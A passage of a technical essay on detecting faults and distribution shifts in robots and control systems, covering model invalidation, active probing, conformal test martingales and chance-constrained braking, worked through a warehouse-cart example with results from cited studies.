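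Engineers can also learn the limits from data. Jin, Baharisangari and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Model Discrimination of Switched Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Inference*, assume a Lipschitz bound, which is a known limit on how fast the true function can change. If the cart took 2.0 metres to stop from 5 km/h, and its stopping distance changes by at most 1 metre for each km/h, its stopping distance from 5.5 km/h must be between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. Many data points give upper and lower limits that contain the true function everywhere. For a simulated robot arm, Jin and colleagues built such limits from 200 samples in each operating mode. The guarantee now depends on the Lipschitz bound, which a patch of oil with a sharp edge would violate.

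### How long a fault can stay undetected

The search gets larger with every reading, so a machine that runs for months can't include its whole history. Harirchi and Ozay therefore work out how much history is enough for a given fault. Let B_T(G) be the set of all records of T commands and readings that a model G can produce. A healthy model G and a fault model F are T-distinguishable if

B_T(G) ∩ B_T(F) = ∅,

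which means that no record of length T fits both. A monitor that checks only the latest T readings against the healthy model is then certain to detect the fault within T readings of its onset, provided the fault persists. To find T, an engineer searches for a record that both models can explain and lengthens it until none exists. The monitor can also detect faults that nobody modelled, but without a guarantee of doing so in time.

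For many models, nobody knows in advance whether this search will end. Harirchi and Ozay settle the simple case of two linear models with n state variables each and no noise, inputs or switching. If the two models can still produce the same record after 2n + 1 readings, they can do so forever.

A healthy and a faulty coasting cart can show the same next speed only if their noise values differ by at least 0.1·x, and the noise limits allow a difference of at most 0.2. At speeds above 2 km/h the required difference is larger than that, so T is 1. If the cart never exceeds 2 km/h, noise can hide the fault at every step, so no T is large enough.

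The worst case is rare. If a is 0.65 and the noise is equally likely to take any value within its limits, 75 percent of readings taken at 1 km/h rule out the healthy model. The share falls to 7.5 percent at 0.1 km/h and to zero at a standstill. So although a large or infinite T means that detection is not guaranteed, it may still be likely.

Harirchi and Ozay tested the method on a simulated building where warm water heats two concrete slabs, which heat four rooms. The fault was a valve stuck half open. The monitor took a reading every five minutes, and T came to 8 readings, or 40 minutes. In the test run, the fault began at reading 51 and the monitor detected it at reading 53.

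The choice of sensors mattered more than their number. As long as one sensor measured the slab behind the faulty valve, 6 or 7 readings were enough. With only the four room temperatures, T exceeded 100, although 2 readings would have been enough without noise or other uncertainty. (For the full set of sensors, the paper gives T as 8 in its main example and 6 in this comparison.)

In *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models*, Harirchi, Yong and Ozay (2017) studied a simulated air-conditioning system with a reading every ten minutes. T was 4 for a fan running at half speed, 8 for a pump stuck at half speed, and 16 for a humidity sensor with a constant error. They also proposed a distinguishability index, which is the smallest difference in noise that would let two models produce the same record, divided by the largest difference the limits allow. For one reading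 from the coasting cart, the index is x/2. If the index levels off below 1 as the record grows, they take this as a practical sign that no finite T exists and that the designer should look for a more precise sensor.

Buildings change slowly, which gives a solver more time for each check. A robot arm running at 15 steps per second leaves less than a tenth of a second per check, and neither study tested a system that fast.

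### Faults hidden by good control

A controller usually has to hold some quantity near a target, where a fault may have very little effect on the readings. In the cart's equation, a appears only multiplied by x, so the healthy and faulty models predict almost the same speeds when the cart is close to a standstill. If the cart slows to 1 km/h as an ordinary precaution because something seems wrong with its brake, it enters the range where no reading is guaranteed to reveal the fault.

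Statistical tests also need more readings at low speeds. Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026), in *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, use a test for Gaussian noise in which the evidence grows with the square of the fault's effect on the residual. For the cart, this effect is proportional to x, so collecting the same evidence takes 25 times as many readings at 1 km/h as at 5 km/h.

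Feedback can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a brake drags, a speed controller adds power and keeps the speed where it should be, so a monitor that checks only the speed finds nothing wrong. Model invalidation avoids this blind spot because it uses the recorded commands, which include the extra power, as well as the readings.

Some faults can be detected only after the machine takes a particular action. Harirchi and Ozay also consider a valve that closes properly but opens only halfway. A building with this fault behaves exactly like a healthy one while its pump is off, so no T exists. If the analysis covers only records in which the pump has come on, T is 8. In their simulation, the pump stayed off for the first 30 readings and the monitor raised no alarm. The monitor detected the fault as soon as the pump came on.

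*Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (Daniels, Teutsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that better control can make faults harder to detect. The simulated system had two state variables, and a mild fault changed one coefficient from 1 to 0.99. The detector keeps a set of the parameter values that fit the data so far, and it reports a fault when the set no longer includes the normal values or is empty.

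The detector found the fault in 84.2 percent of 120 runs with a fixed controller, but in only 44.2 percent with a controller that updated its model during the run. The fault made the fixed controller track its target imperfectly. The updating controller tracked the target better, so its commands varied less and the data were less informative, even though a constraint required it to keep its commands varied.

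### Probing on purpose

Someone who suspects that the valve opens only halfway can find out by switching on the pump, without waiting for a cold day. Control engineers call this active fault detection, and the deliberate action is a probe.

*Optimal Input Design for Affine Model Discrimination with Applications in Intention-Aware Vehicles* (2017) formulates the problem as finding the sequence of commands that minimizes a chosen quantity while guaranteeing that only one of several candidate models can fit the readings, for any starting state and noise within their limits. If that quantity is speed, the solution for the coasting cart is to coast from just over 2 km/h. *ZETA* (2025), a software library for fault diagnosis, includes a program that computes such sequences for linear models by separating the sets of outputs that the models can produce.

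Unlike these methods, which need a list of candidate faults, the controller of Daniels and colleagues needs only a range for each parameter. At every step, it minimises the usual tracking cost plus a second cost that grows with the estimated volume of the set of parameter values still possible. The second cost is multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, which is large while the set is large and falls to zero once the set is small enough, so probing stops when there is little left to learn. In the same simulation, this controller exposed the mild fault in 99.2 percent of runs. When it detected the fault, it took 3.9 steps on average, compared with 5.9 for the fixed controller.

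Probing helped less with a severe fault, because the fault itself disturbed the system enough to be detected. Both controllers exposed it in all 120 runs, and the fixed controller did so slightly sooner, after 1.0 steps on average compared with 1.3 for the probing controller.

Münster and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated chain of six masses joined by springs. They added a small designed force to the ordinary load and set each test's threshold so that 5 percent of healthy runs gave false alarms. The table shows how often each test detected a 0.5 percent loss of stiffness within 16 seconds.

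| Fault | Begins after | Ordinary load only | Best designed force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three springs, known in advance | 3 seconds | 62% | 100% |
| Three springs, known in advance | 8 seconds | 36% | 99% |
| One spring, not known which | 3 seconds | 15% | 68% |
| One spring, not known which | 8 seconds | 10% | 37% |

With a 5 percent loss, the ordinary load already exposed practically every fault, and the designed force only shortened the delay. The lower figures for the single spring partly reflect a smaller fault and a load whose frequencies drifted. To isolate the effect of not knowing where the fault was, the researchers gave another version of the method the right spring to test. It detected 88 percent of the early faults, against 68 percent without that information.

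### When a fault and a blind spot coincide

The robot with the loose wheel is an obvious candidate for a probe because it can't tell whether it is lost or broken. Banerjee and Goan argue in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* that passive observation can't distinguish the two. They propose an architecture that measures the coupling between uncertainty about the robot's state and uncertainty about its dynamics. When the coupling is high, the robot probes and tightens its safety limits until the coupling falls.

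Their experiment used Walker2D, a standard simulation of a two-legged robot, with a controller trained under normal conditions. In one severe case, hiding some sensor readings alone cut performance by 19 percent, and changing the dynamics alone cut it by 27 percent. Both disturbances together cut it by 77 percent, more than the 46 percent sum of the separate losses.

That case is far from typical. Banerjee and Goan tested 120 configurations and counted an excess as meaningful if the combined loss exceeded the sum by more than 5 percent of normal performance. About 13 percent of configurations met this standard, including about 23 percent of those where the robot's commands took effect late and 9 percent of those where they did not. The largest excess was 52 percent of normal performance.

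The experiment doesn't establish why the losses compound. Confusion between state and dynamics is a plausible cause, but purely mechanical failures could produce the same results, because two disturbances that a walking robot can survive separately may together topple it, regardless of what it knows.

The coupling measure has more serious problems. In theory it is the mutual information between the state s and the dynamics θ,

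I(s; θ) = H(s) + H(θ) − H(s, θ),

where H is entropy. The mutual information is zero when learning one would reveal nothing about the other. The joint term H(s, θ) is too expensive to compute, so Banerjee and Goan drop it and use the sum of two separate scores as an upper bound.

The dropped term, the joint entropy, distinguishes coupled from uncoupled uncertainty. Suppose s and θ are each as uncertain as a fair coin. If the coins are independent, the mutual information is zero. If they always land the same way, it is one bit. The sum H(s) + H(θ) is two bits in both cases. For continuous quantities such as joint angles, the joint entropy can be negative, so the sum isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on the mutual information. Banerjee and Goan reply that the measure only has to rise and fall with the coupling, but in the coin example it doesn't.

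The score for the state doesn't come from the robot's observations. The formula is

σ_s = m + d·(1 + m),

where m is the fraction of sensor readings that are missing and d is 0.3 for each time step of delay, up to a maximum of 1. Somebody has to tell the robot both numbers. A robot that knew its commands were arriving one step late would already have most of its diagnosis.

The other score is the prediction error of five small networks, trained on 300 normal steps and then frozen. It is therefore a residual, not a measure of disagreement among the networks. With delayed commands alone, the published average of the coupling measure was 0.332. The formula adds 0.3 for a delay of even one step, so the networks can have added at most 0.032, less than the 0.036 they added in undisturbed walking. This suggests that the measure rose because the researchers had entered the delay.

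The most promising result is that the measure spiked just before the robot's forward speed collapsed. The missing sensors and the delay stayed fixed during the disturbed part of the run, so the spikes must have come from the prediction error. A plain residual would therefore have given the same warning. The measure also averaged 0.496 with both disturbances present, slightly below the 0.5 threshold for declaring a trap.

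Banerjee and Goan tested the loss of performance and calculated the measure. They did not test the probing policy or the safety limits that tighten with the measure, and they say that how to set those limits remains an open problem. The robot also couldn't have learned from a probe, because its networks were frozen. Banerjee and Goan froze them because networks that kept learning would absorb the changed dynamics, and the error signal would disappear. They propose running two sets of networks, one frozen as a reference and one that learns from the probes. The simpler simulations of Daniels and Münster and their colleagues are better evidence for probing, because their controllers did probe.

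### What must be safe before a probe

A probe is most useful when the robot doesn't know how the world will respond, but that is also when an unusual action is most dangerous. Suppose the cart suspects that the floor has been mopped and could find out by braking hard. It would stop in about 2.0 metres on a dry floor and 3.2 metres on a wet one. With 2.5 metres of clear aisle, the test is safe only if the floor is dry, which the cart doesn't yet know.

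The probe therefore has to be safe under every model the data have not yet excluded, including the faulty ones. Every position and speed the cart could reach during the probe must be acceptable, and from each of them the cart must still have a fallback that works under all of those models. Uncertainty about its present state must also be small enough, because a cart that may be a metre closer to the crossing than estimated needs another metre of clear aisle.

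Capping the strength of the probe, as Münster and colleagues do, limits the disturbance but does not prove any of this. Daniels and colleagues come closer with a controller that surrounds each planned path with a tube containing every state that any remaining model and any permitted disturbance could produce. The controller accepts only plans whose tubes stay within the safety limits, so the probing cost can only affect which safe plan it selects.

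However, the tubes shrink as data rule out models. If another fault then produces behaviour that the earlier data had excluded, the tubes do not cover it until new readings contradict the remaining models. The guarantee also depends on the original range of parameters, and Daniels and colleagues say that finding a suitable range is still an open problem. They say the system should shut down immediately if the readings no longer fit anything in that range.

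Sometimes no probe meets these conditions. The aisle may be too short, people may be walking through it, or the possible faults may include complete brake failure. Moving to an empty aisle lets the cart test for a dragging brake, but not for a puddle in the aisle it left. A cart that can't test safely has to act as though the worst remaining model were true, even if that means standing still until a person checks the floor.

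## Separating a changed world from a wrong model, and locating the change

An alarm from a betting monitor doesn't show whether the cart's braking model was wrong from the start or became wrong later. It also doesn't identify the cause, since a mopped floor, a worn brake pad and a speed sensor that reads too low can each make the cart stop later than predicted.

To find out when the error began, an engineer needs another test that compares recent data with earlier data instead of with the model. Suppose the model has always predicted stopping distances 30 centimetres too short. The monitor that checks data against the model will eventually raise an alarm, but this month's stops will look like last month's. If the floor changed last Tuesday, the monitor will eventually raise an alarm, and the stops before Tuesday will also differ from those after it.

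### Two tests and four results

| | Recent data resemble earlier data | Recent data differ from earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| Data fit the uncertainty set | Neither test gives a reason to intervene. | The world has probably moved within the set. A brake pad has worn a little, and the safety guarantee still holds. |
| Data do not fit the set | The model was probably always wrong. Somebody entered the wrong braking formula. | The world has probably changed. Somebody has spilled oil. |

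Each cell gives only the most likely explanation, because a test can fail to raise an alarm for lack of data. Just after a small change, usually neither test has raised an alarm, so the cart's results fall in the top left cell. If the check against the model then raises an alarm before the comparison over time does, the results move to the bottom left cell, and reach the bottom right only when the second alarm is raised. An engineer who acts while the results are in the bottom left cell will blame the model for a problem caused by the floor.

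A change that came before monitoring began can leave the cart in the bottom left cell permanently. If a contractor resurfaced the floor at the weekend and the monitor started on Monday, every stop it recorded is from the new floor. Stops recorded when the engineers built the model can distinguish a wrong model from a changed world, provided the engineers did not use them to fit the model. If the model also fails on those earlier stops, it was wrong from the start, but if it fits them, something changed between then and the start of monitoring.

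Two alarms can also mislead, because a cart that enters a corridor its model always described wrongly will set off both tests. If the evidence against the model was growing before the data changed, the model was already wrong. Comparing stops only with others from the same corridor also helps.

### Ranking each stop among the earlier ones

A conformal test martingale is a standard way to compare recent data with earlier data. It starts from a score for how unusual each observation is, which for the cart can be the size of the residual. If n earlier stops have known scores and the new stop has score v, the new stop's conformal p-value is

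p = [ (number of scores above v) + u · (number of scores equal to v) ] / (n + 1).

The scores equal to v include the new stop's own, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. After 19 stops, a new stop with the largest residual so far gets a p-value between 0 and 0.05, and one with the tenth largest of the twenty gets one between 0.45 and 0.50.

If the stops are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference, the new stop is equally likely to take any rank. The p-values are then independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This is true for any distribution of residuals and any braking model, however bad, so a constant fault in the model does not make an alarm more likely.

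A monitor can bet against this even spread. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the payoff 1 + ε·(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1 the payoff is 1.5 − p, which is larger for small p-values and averages 1 when p-values are evenly spread. The bettor's wealth is the test martingale, where a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The alarm threshold of 1/α and the limit on false alarms are the same as in the betting monitor for models.

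Ranking discards the size of the error. A stop that is 1.2 metres too long and one that is 20 centimetres too long get the same p-value if each is the worst so far. Under this payoff, each stop can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, so reaching a wealth of 20 takes at least eight stops, however large the change.

### How new data contaminate the reference pool

Ordinary conformal tests add every new observation to the pool against which later ones are compared. Suppose the pool holds 100 dry stops when the floor becomes permanently wet, and every wet stop has a larger residual than every dry one. Once k wet stops have joined the pool, the next wet stop can rank anywhere among the wet ones, so its p-value is spread evenly between 0 and (k + 1)/(k + 101).

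| Wet stops already in the pool | Largest possible p-value | Average payoff at the next stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

A change this large would trigger an alarm long before the pool filled with wet stops. A smaller change might not trigger one, because the evidence weakens while the monitor is still collecting it. If the pool started with no dry stops, the p-values would be evenly spread from the first day.

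In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show both effects in simulation. They changed the share of one class from 25 to 75 percent, which reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10 percent. When the shifted data began with the first observation, the martingales did not grow. Even when 100 ordinary observations came first, the martingales detected the shift in only a small fraction of 50 runs. Slow drifts were also hard to detect, and a harmless drift produced much the same martingales as a harmful one.

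One test compares the model's current error rate with its error rate on the original data. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current rate exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. It can therefore detect a harmful shift that happened before monitoring began, as long as somebody kept the original data.

### Keeping the pool fixed

*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) avoids contamination by keeping the pool fixed. But any fixed pool is slightly unrepresentative by chance. If its stops happen to be slightly shorter than usual, new stops will keep ranking slightly high, and a bettor's winnings could grow large without any change in the world.

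Shaer and colleagues deduct a penalty from every bet to prevent this. Let p now be the share of reference scores that are no larger than the new one. The payoff is

1 + κ · [ η·(p − 0.5) − |η|·b ],

where η is the size and direction of the bet, κ is a scaling constant that keeps the payoff from going negative, and b is a bound on the error caused by the limited pool. A common choice is b = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the chance that the bound fails. For δ = 0.05, b is about 0.14 with 100 reference stops and 0.04 with 1,000. A change pays only if it moves the average rank away from the middle by more than that. Because the bound can fail, the overall limit on false alarms rises to α + (1 − α)δ, or 9.75 percent when both are 5 percent.

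The penalty makes late changes hard to detect. In an unchanged world every bet loses money on average, and the monitor has to recover those losses after the change. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured this on simulated data whose mean shifted by one standard deviation. The method by Shaer and colleagues took a median of 24 observations to detect the shift when it came at once, and 216 when it came after 4,000 unchanged observations.

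Their remedy, published in October 2026, divides the initial wealth of 1 among bettors, one for each possible starting time. Each bettor holds its share as cash until it starts, so the one that starts just after the change has lost nothing. Giacobbe and colleagues used a similar idea when they opened new betting accounts during a run. The later a bettor starts, the smaller its share. By the paper's formula, the bettor that starts after 4,000 observations has about 2.5 millionths of the total. On its own, it needs log-wealth growth of about 16 to reach the threshold for α = 0.05, compared with 3.0 for a bettor that started with everything. The extra growth needed increases only with the logarithm of the waiting time. Liu and colleagues prove that no monitor with a permanent limit on false alarms can avoid an extra requirement of that order.

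Another test of the method used photographs, with a classifier's uncertainty about each image as the score. With 1,000 reference images and corruption that began after 8,000 clean ones, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. The analysis assumes independent scores and a change to one new, fixed distribution.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the penalty by calculating the exact probability of each rank. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. In an unchanged world, the chance that new observation number t falls into a particular gap is

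(1 + number of earlier new observations in that gap) / (n + t).

Nine reference stops create ten gaps, and the first new stop has a 1 in 10 chance of landing in each. If it lands in the top gap, the second new stop has a 2 in 11 chance of landing there too, because the first landing is evidence that the gap is wide. Bets with odds set by these probabilities are exactly fair, so the overall limit on false alarms stays at α.

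The gain is greatest when the reference pool is small. With 20 reference images, this test detected 80 percent of severe image corruptions within 28 images. The ordinary conformal test needed 176, and the penalised test did not reach 80 percent within 5,000. For late changes, though, Kuang and Xia's bound on the delay grows with the square root of the waiting time, much faster than the logarithmic growth of Liu and colleagues' bound.

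Some changes don't move the average rank. If a loose brake makes some stops too long and others too short by about as much, the signed residuals spread out in both directions and the average rank stays in the middle. Kuang and Xia found that tests of average rank almost never detected such symmetric changes within 1,000 observations, while a version that bets on extreme ranks detected nearly all of them. For the cart, ignoring the sign of the residual has much the same effect as betting on extreme ranks.

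A small pool also limits what any such test can achieve, however long it runs. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and their mean shifts by μ standard deviations. Kuang and Xia prove that if a test's false-alarm limit holds for every possible distribution, its chance of ever detecting the shift is at most

Φ( √n·|μ| − Φ⁻¹(1 − α) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a shift of half a standard deviation and α = 0.05, this is 47 percent with 10 reference stops and 97 percent with 50. Endless new data reveal the new world precisely but add nothing to what the cart knows about the old one.

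### WATCH: changed inputs or changed rules

A comparison over time also responds to harmless changes. If the cart starts carrying heavy loads more often, and heavy stops scatter more, large residuals become more common even though each load still brakes as before. This is covariate shift. WATCH corrects for mild cases by giving each reference stop a weight

w(x) ≈ g(x) / f(x),

where f is the old distribution of inputs and g is the new one. If heavy loads made up 10 percent of the old stops and make up 40 percent of the new ones, each heavy stop in the pool gets a weight of 4 and each light one a weight of two thirds. The p-value then adds up normalised weights instead of counting stops. A classifier that learns to tell old inputs from new ones estimates the weights during operation.

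A monitor that uses only the inputs, not the outcomes, triggers this correction. It scores each input by its distance from the nearest earlier input. Together with the main, weighted monitor, it also provides a diagnosis.

| Input-only monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, corrected by the weights |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
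| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues tested the framework on records of medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconducting materials, and on corrupted versions of the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the medical data shifted harmlessly after 500 of 3,000 test points, the model's predicted ranges still contained the true value at least 90 percent of the time. An ordinary conformal test raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. On CIFAR-10, WATCH raised no alarm for slight or moderate changes in brightness, but did for the most severe.

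For concept shift, they measured the average number of observations between the change and the alarm. Every method had a false-alarm limit of 1 percent. The last column is for a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks how often the true value falls outside the predicted range.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary conformal test | Direct test of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
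| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weights help avoid needless alarms, but they did not speed up detection. The speed advantage over the direct test comes from conformal testing in general. A delay of more than 100 observations is long for a cart approaching a crossing, though a cart that brakes hundreds of times a day would collect that many within a shift.

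The diagnosis of concept shift depends on the input-only monitor not having raised an alarm, but that monitor may only be slow to detect a change. The opposite error is also possible. When the cart overshoots on a slippery floor, its inputs change too, so both monitors may raise alarms, and WATCH would then report extreme covariate shift even though the rules have changed. Poorly estimated weights can also set off the main monitor, because it tests jointly whether the rules are unchanged and whether the weights are right.

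### Why robot data break the guarantee

A robot can check its predictions against the cart's next state within seconds and with no human effort, whereas a hospital may have to wait days for a patient's outcome or need an expert to judge it. The difficulty is that the cart's successive states depend on each other.

The first four versions of the WATCH paper claimed that the weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution, as long as the weights are right. In the fifth version, Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample with three observations and add a condition called bag sufficiency. It requires each new observation to be independent of the order of the earlier ones, once their unordered collection (the bag) is known. The correction does not affect their experiments, which draw observations independently. They credit the AI model Claude Opus 5 with helping to find the gap.

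Raw robot states violate this condition. The cart's next speed depends on its current speed, the latest entry in the record, but a bag doesn't show which entry came last.

Ignoring this can quickly produce false alarms. Suppose the brakes warm up on the cart's first morning, and each stop is a little longer than the one before. Every stop has the largest residual so far, and with the payoff 1.5 − p the expected wealth passes 20 at the eleventh stop. The brakes warm up like this every morning, so neither the cart nor the floor has changed.

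Kumar and colleagues had a related problem with their simulated robot arm. They first set an alarm threshold from separately sampled transitions, and it fired on more than 98 percent of normal steps when the arm ran continuously. Prediction errors during a continuous run were five to ten times larger than in the samples, which the paper attributes to the correlation between steps and the different mix of states and actions. Setting the threshold from 300 steps of normal running reduced the false alarm rate to below 1 percent, but did not provide an anytime-valid guarantee.

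One way to restore the guarantee is to treat a whole run as a single observation, since mornings may be exchangeable even though the stops within a morning are not. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, where each run of an aircraft along a runway is one episode. This delays the alarm, because a test that needs 15 observations now needs 15 mornings. Hindy and colleagues therefore use such alarms only for decisions about later deployments, such as retraining, and say that a sudden danger needs an immediate fallback within the episode.

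Another way is to rank each example only among earlier examples with the same class label, as Vovk (2020) does in *Testing for concept shift online*. This gives a test for concept shift that works even when the order of the labels is far from random. Vovk multiplies the test's wealth by that of a separate test on the labels, which splits the evidence for any change into one part for concept shift and one for a shift in the labels.

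The cart could similarly rank each stop only among stops with the same state and action. In a Markov process, successive states are not independent draws from one distribution, but the outcomes of repeating one action in one state are, as long as the world stays the same. The cart could therefore run a separate test for each state and action, divide the false-alarm limit among the tests, and keep the guarantee. This requires the state to include everything that carries over from one stop to the next, such as brake temperature. Evidence would also accumulate slowly, because each test would use only the outcomes for its own state and action and would have a higher threshold. The robot on the line of cells would need 22 tests, one for each cell and direction, each with a threshold of 440 instead of 20.

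### Where to attach the monitors

Whether a monitor detects a change depends on which part of the system it watches. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, imagines an observer who records only whether a warehouse robot succeeds or fails. If the robot copes with new lighting, the observer's record shows no change. In a simulated robot task where the table changed colour partway through, a conformal martingale grew sharply when computed from the camera images, but not when computed from features that Majumdar had trained to hide such changes.

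Hindy and colleagues use this dependence to locate faults. Their simulated aircraft uses a camera to steer along a runway. One monitor tracks the images, and another tracks the aircraft's sideways and heading errors. Camera noise should mainly affect the images, while a new airport should also change the aircraft's path.

Each monitor trains a small neural network to tell which of two samples is more recent. If the world hasn't changed, no network can do better than guessing. A correct answer multiplies the monitor's wealth by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54, so reaching the threshold of 100 takes at least 13 correct answers. The image monitor detected camera noise after 15 samples on average, so its network must have been right almost every time. An ordinary conformal test took 38 samples. For the new airport, the monitor took 22 samples and the conformal test took 63.

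Both monitors eventually raise an alarm for either fault, so the diagnosis depends on which alarm comes first. The correct alarm came first in all trials of these two faults. With a third monitor for changes in brightness, the correct alarm came first in 89 percent of brightness shifts. The method also detected added noise and changed starting positions on a physical robot that floats over a granite table.

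The repair depended on the diagnosis, because the remedy for camera noise was a new sensor and the remedy for a new airport was retraining with extra weight on recent data. The table gives the mean squared error of the aircraft's position and heading estimates, which was 0.17 before either fault.

| Fault | No remedy | Retraining on all data equally | Remedy for the other fault | Matching remedy |
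|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

Neither monitor tests the rules directly. A wet runway might change the aircraft's path and set off the monitor meant to detect a new airport, but retraining the camera model would not restore the tires' grip.

### Sensor faults and changed dynamics

TRIAGE, the controller by Kumar and colleagues that matches each remedy to its cause, does include a check on the dynamics. It computes two scores at every step:

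- The sensor score measures how far the current readings lie from those in normal operation, allowing for the usual spread and correlation of the readings (the Mahalanobis distance).
- The dynamics score is the difference between the observed change in the readings and the average prediction of five neural networks. It is a residual, not a measure of disagreement.

Noisy readings would normally increase the residual too. To prevent this, Kumar and colleagues trained the networks on clean and artificially noisy readings, using the clean change as the correct answer for both. A high sensor score makes the controller replace the readings with an average of five new ones, and a high dynamics score makes it reduce its commands by 30 percent.

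The task was to lift a cube with a simulated arm. For each condition, the table gives the percentage of 1,000 attempts that succeeded.

| Condition | No intervention | Both remedies whenever either score is high | Matching remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100.0 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| Sensor noise | 63.8 | 80.6 | 94.2 |
| Cube twice as heavy | 72.4 | 70.1 | 84.2 |
| Both disturbances | 44.6 | 59.4 | 80.4 |

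The scores separated the two causes fairly well. With noisy sensors, the sensor score was high on 85.2 percent of steps and the dynamics score on 1.8 percent. With the heavier cube, the sensor score was high on 6.1 percent of steps and the dynamics score on 12.4 percent. That last figure is low because the extra weight affects the arm only while it grips and holds the cube.

The five fresh readings are the simulator's true state with new noise added, so a physical robot would need a different repair. Kumar and colleagues suggest a filter or a learned noise remover but did not test either on the arm.

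They also report a correlation of only 0.048 between the two kinds of score, but they measured it on 21,324 pedestrian detections in video, not on the arm. The arm's trigger rates are more relevant. With the heavier cube, at least one score was high on 17.2 percent of steps, so both must have been high on about 1.3 percent. If the scores were independent, both would have been high on about 0.8 percent.

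The sensor score measures distance from normal readings, so an accurate reading from an unfamiliar place also scores high. A cart entering a new hall might start correcting sensors that work perfectly, and these tests do not cover that case. The experiments used random noise, and a sensor that always reads slightly too low could be harder to recognise.

The dynamics score responds when errors grow beyond their level in a normal run, so it is closer to a comparison over time than to a test of the model. Its threshold is 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the errors in that run, so a model that was always somewhat wrong gets a higher threshold. If the cube was already too heavy during the run's 300 steps, the controller treats the extra weight as normal.

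## Chance-constrained control and conservative fallback

Even when no monitor has raised an alarm, the cart has to choose how fast to drive and when to brake without knowing exactly how the floor will respond. A chance constraint turns that uncertainty into a limit on its choices. Let u be the command and ξ everything uncertain about the outcome, such as friction. Let h(u, ξ) be a quantity that must not exceed zero, such as the stopping distance minus the clear distance ahead. The constraint is

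Pr( h(u, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. Among the commands that satisfy it, the controller picks the one that does the job best.

### From a probability to a margin

A controller that replans many times a second needs something quicker to check than a probability. For a Gaussian quantity, the chance constraint reduces to an ordinary inequality. Suppose the cart's final position Z follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and has to stay below a limit L. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function,

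Pr(Z ≤ L) = Φ( (L − m)/σ ),

which is at least 1 − δ exactly when

m + z·σ ≤ L, with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).

The controller therefore aims short of the limit by the margin z·σ. For δ = 0.01, z is about 2.33, so a cart whose stopping point has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres aims about 12 centimetres short of the line. The margin shrinks in proportion to σ, so a cart with a more accurate model of its floor can safely stop closer to the line. Making failures ten times rarer raises z only from 2.33 to 3.09.

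### The cart at two metres per second

Friction μ limits a wheeled vehicle's deceleration to μg, where g is 9.81 m/s². A cart that brakes at this limit from speed v stops within

d = v²/(2μg).

The cart's figures in this section are original worked arithmetic from this formula, not results from a cited source.

Suppose the cart travels at 2 m/s and its controller models the friction coefficient μ as normally distributed with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.05. The stopping distance isn't normally distributed, because it is inversely proportional to μ. But lower friction always means a longer stop, so the controller can apply the margin to friction and then convert the result to a distance. The lower 1 percent value of friction is 0.6 − 2.33 × 0.05, or about 0.48, which gives a stopping distance of about 0.42 metres. At the mean friction the cart needs 0.34 metres, so the 99 percent requirement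 adds only 8 centimetres.

Now somebody mops the floor and friction drops to 0.2. The cart needs 1.02 metres to stop, so it reaches the end of its 0.42 metres still moving at about 1.5 m/s. This happens at every stop from the same initial speed, so the 99 percent guarantee no longer holds. Under the cart's belief, a friction of 0.2 is eight standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of friction that low or lower is about 6 in 10¹⁶.

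A stricter requirement does surprisingly little to help.

| Required probability of stopping in time | Friction the cart plans for | Clear distance it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.38 m |
| 99% | 0.48 | 0.42 m |
| 99.9% | 0.45 | 0.46 m |
| 99.9999% | 0.36 | 0.56 m |

Even with an accepted failure rate of one in a million, the cart keeps little more than half the distance it needs on the wet floor. Every row is calculated from the same belief about friction, which is now wrong.

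The formula also underestimates stopping distance, because brakes take time to act. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models a passenger car's brakes with a build-up time constant of 150 milliseconds. A cart with the same lag would need about 0.67 metres to stop instead of 0.42, and about 1.30 on the wet floor. The gap was larger in a driving simulator in *OSC2Runner* (2026), where a car on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.4 took 125.4 metres to stop, compared with the formula's 70.5.

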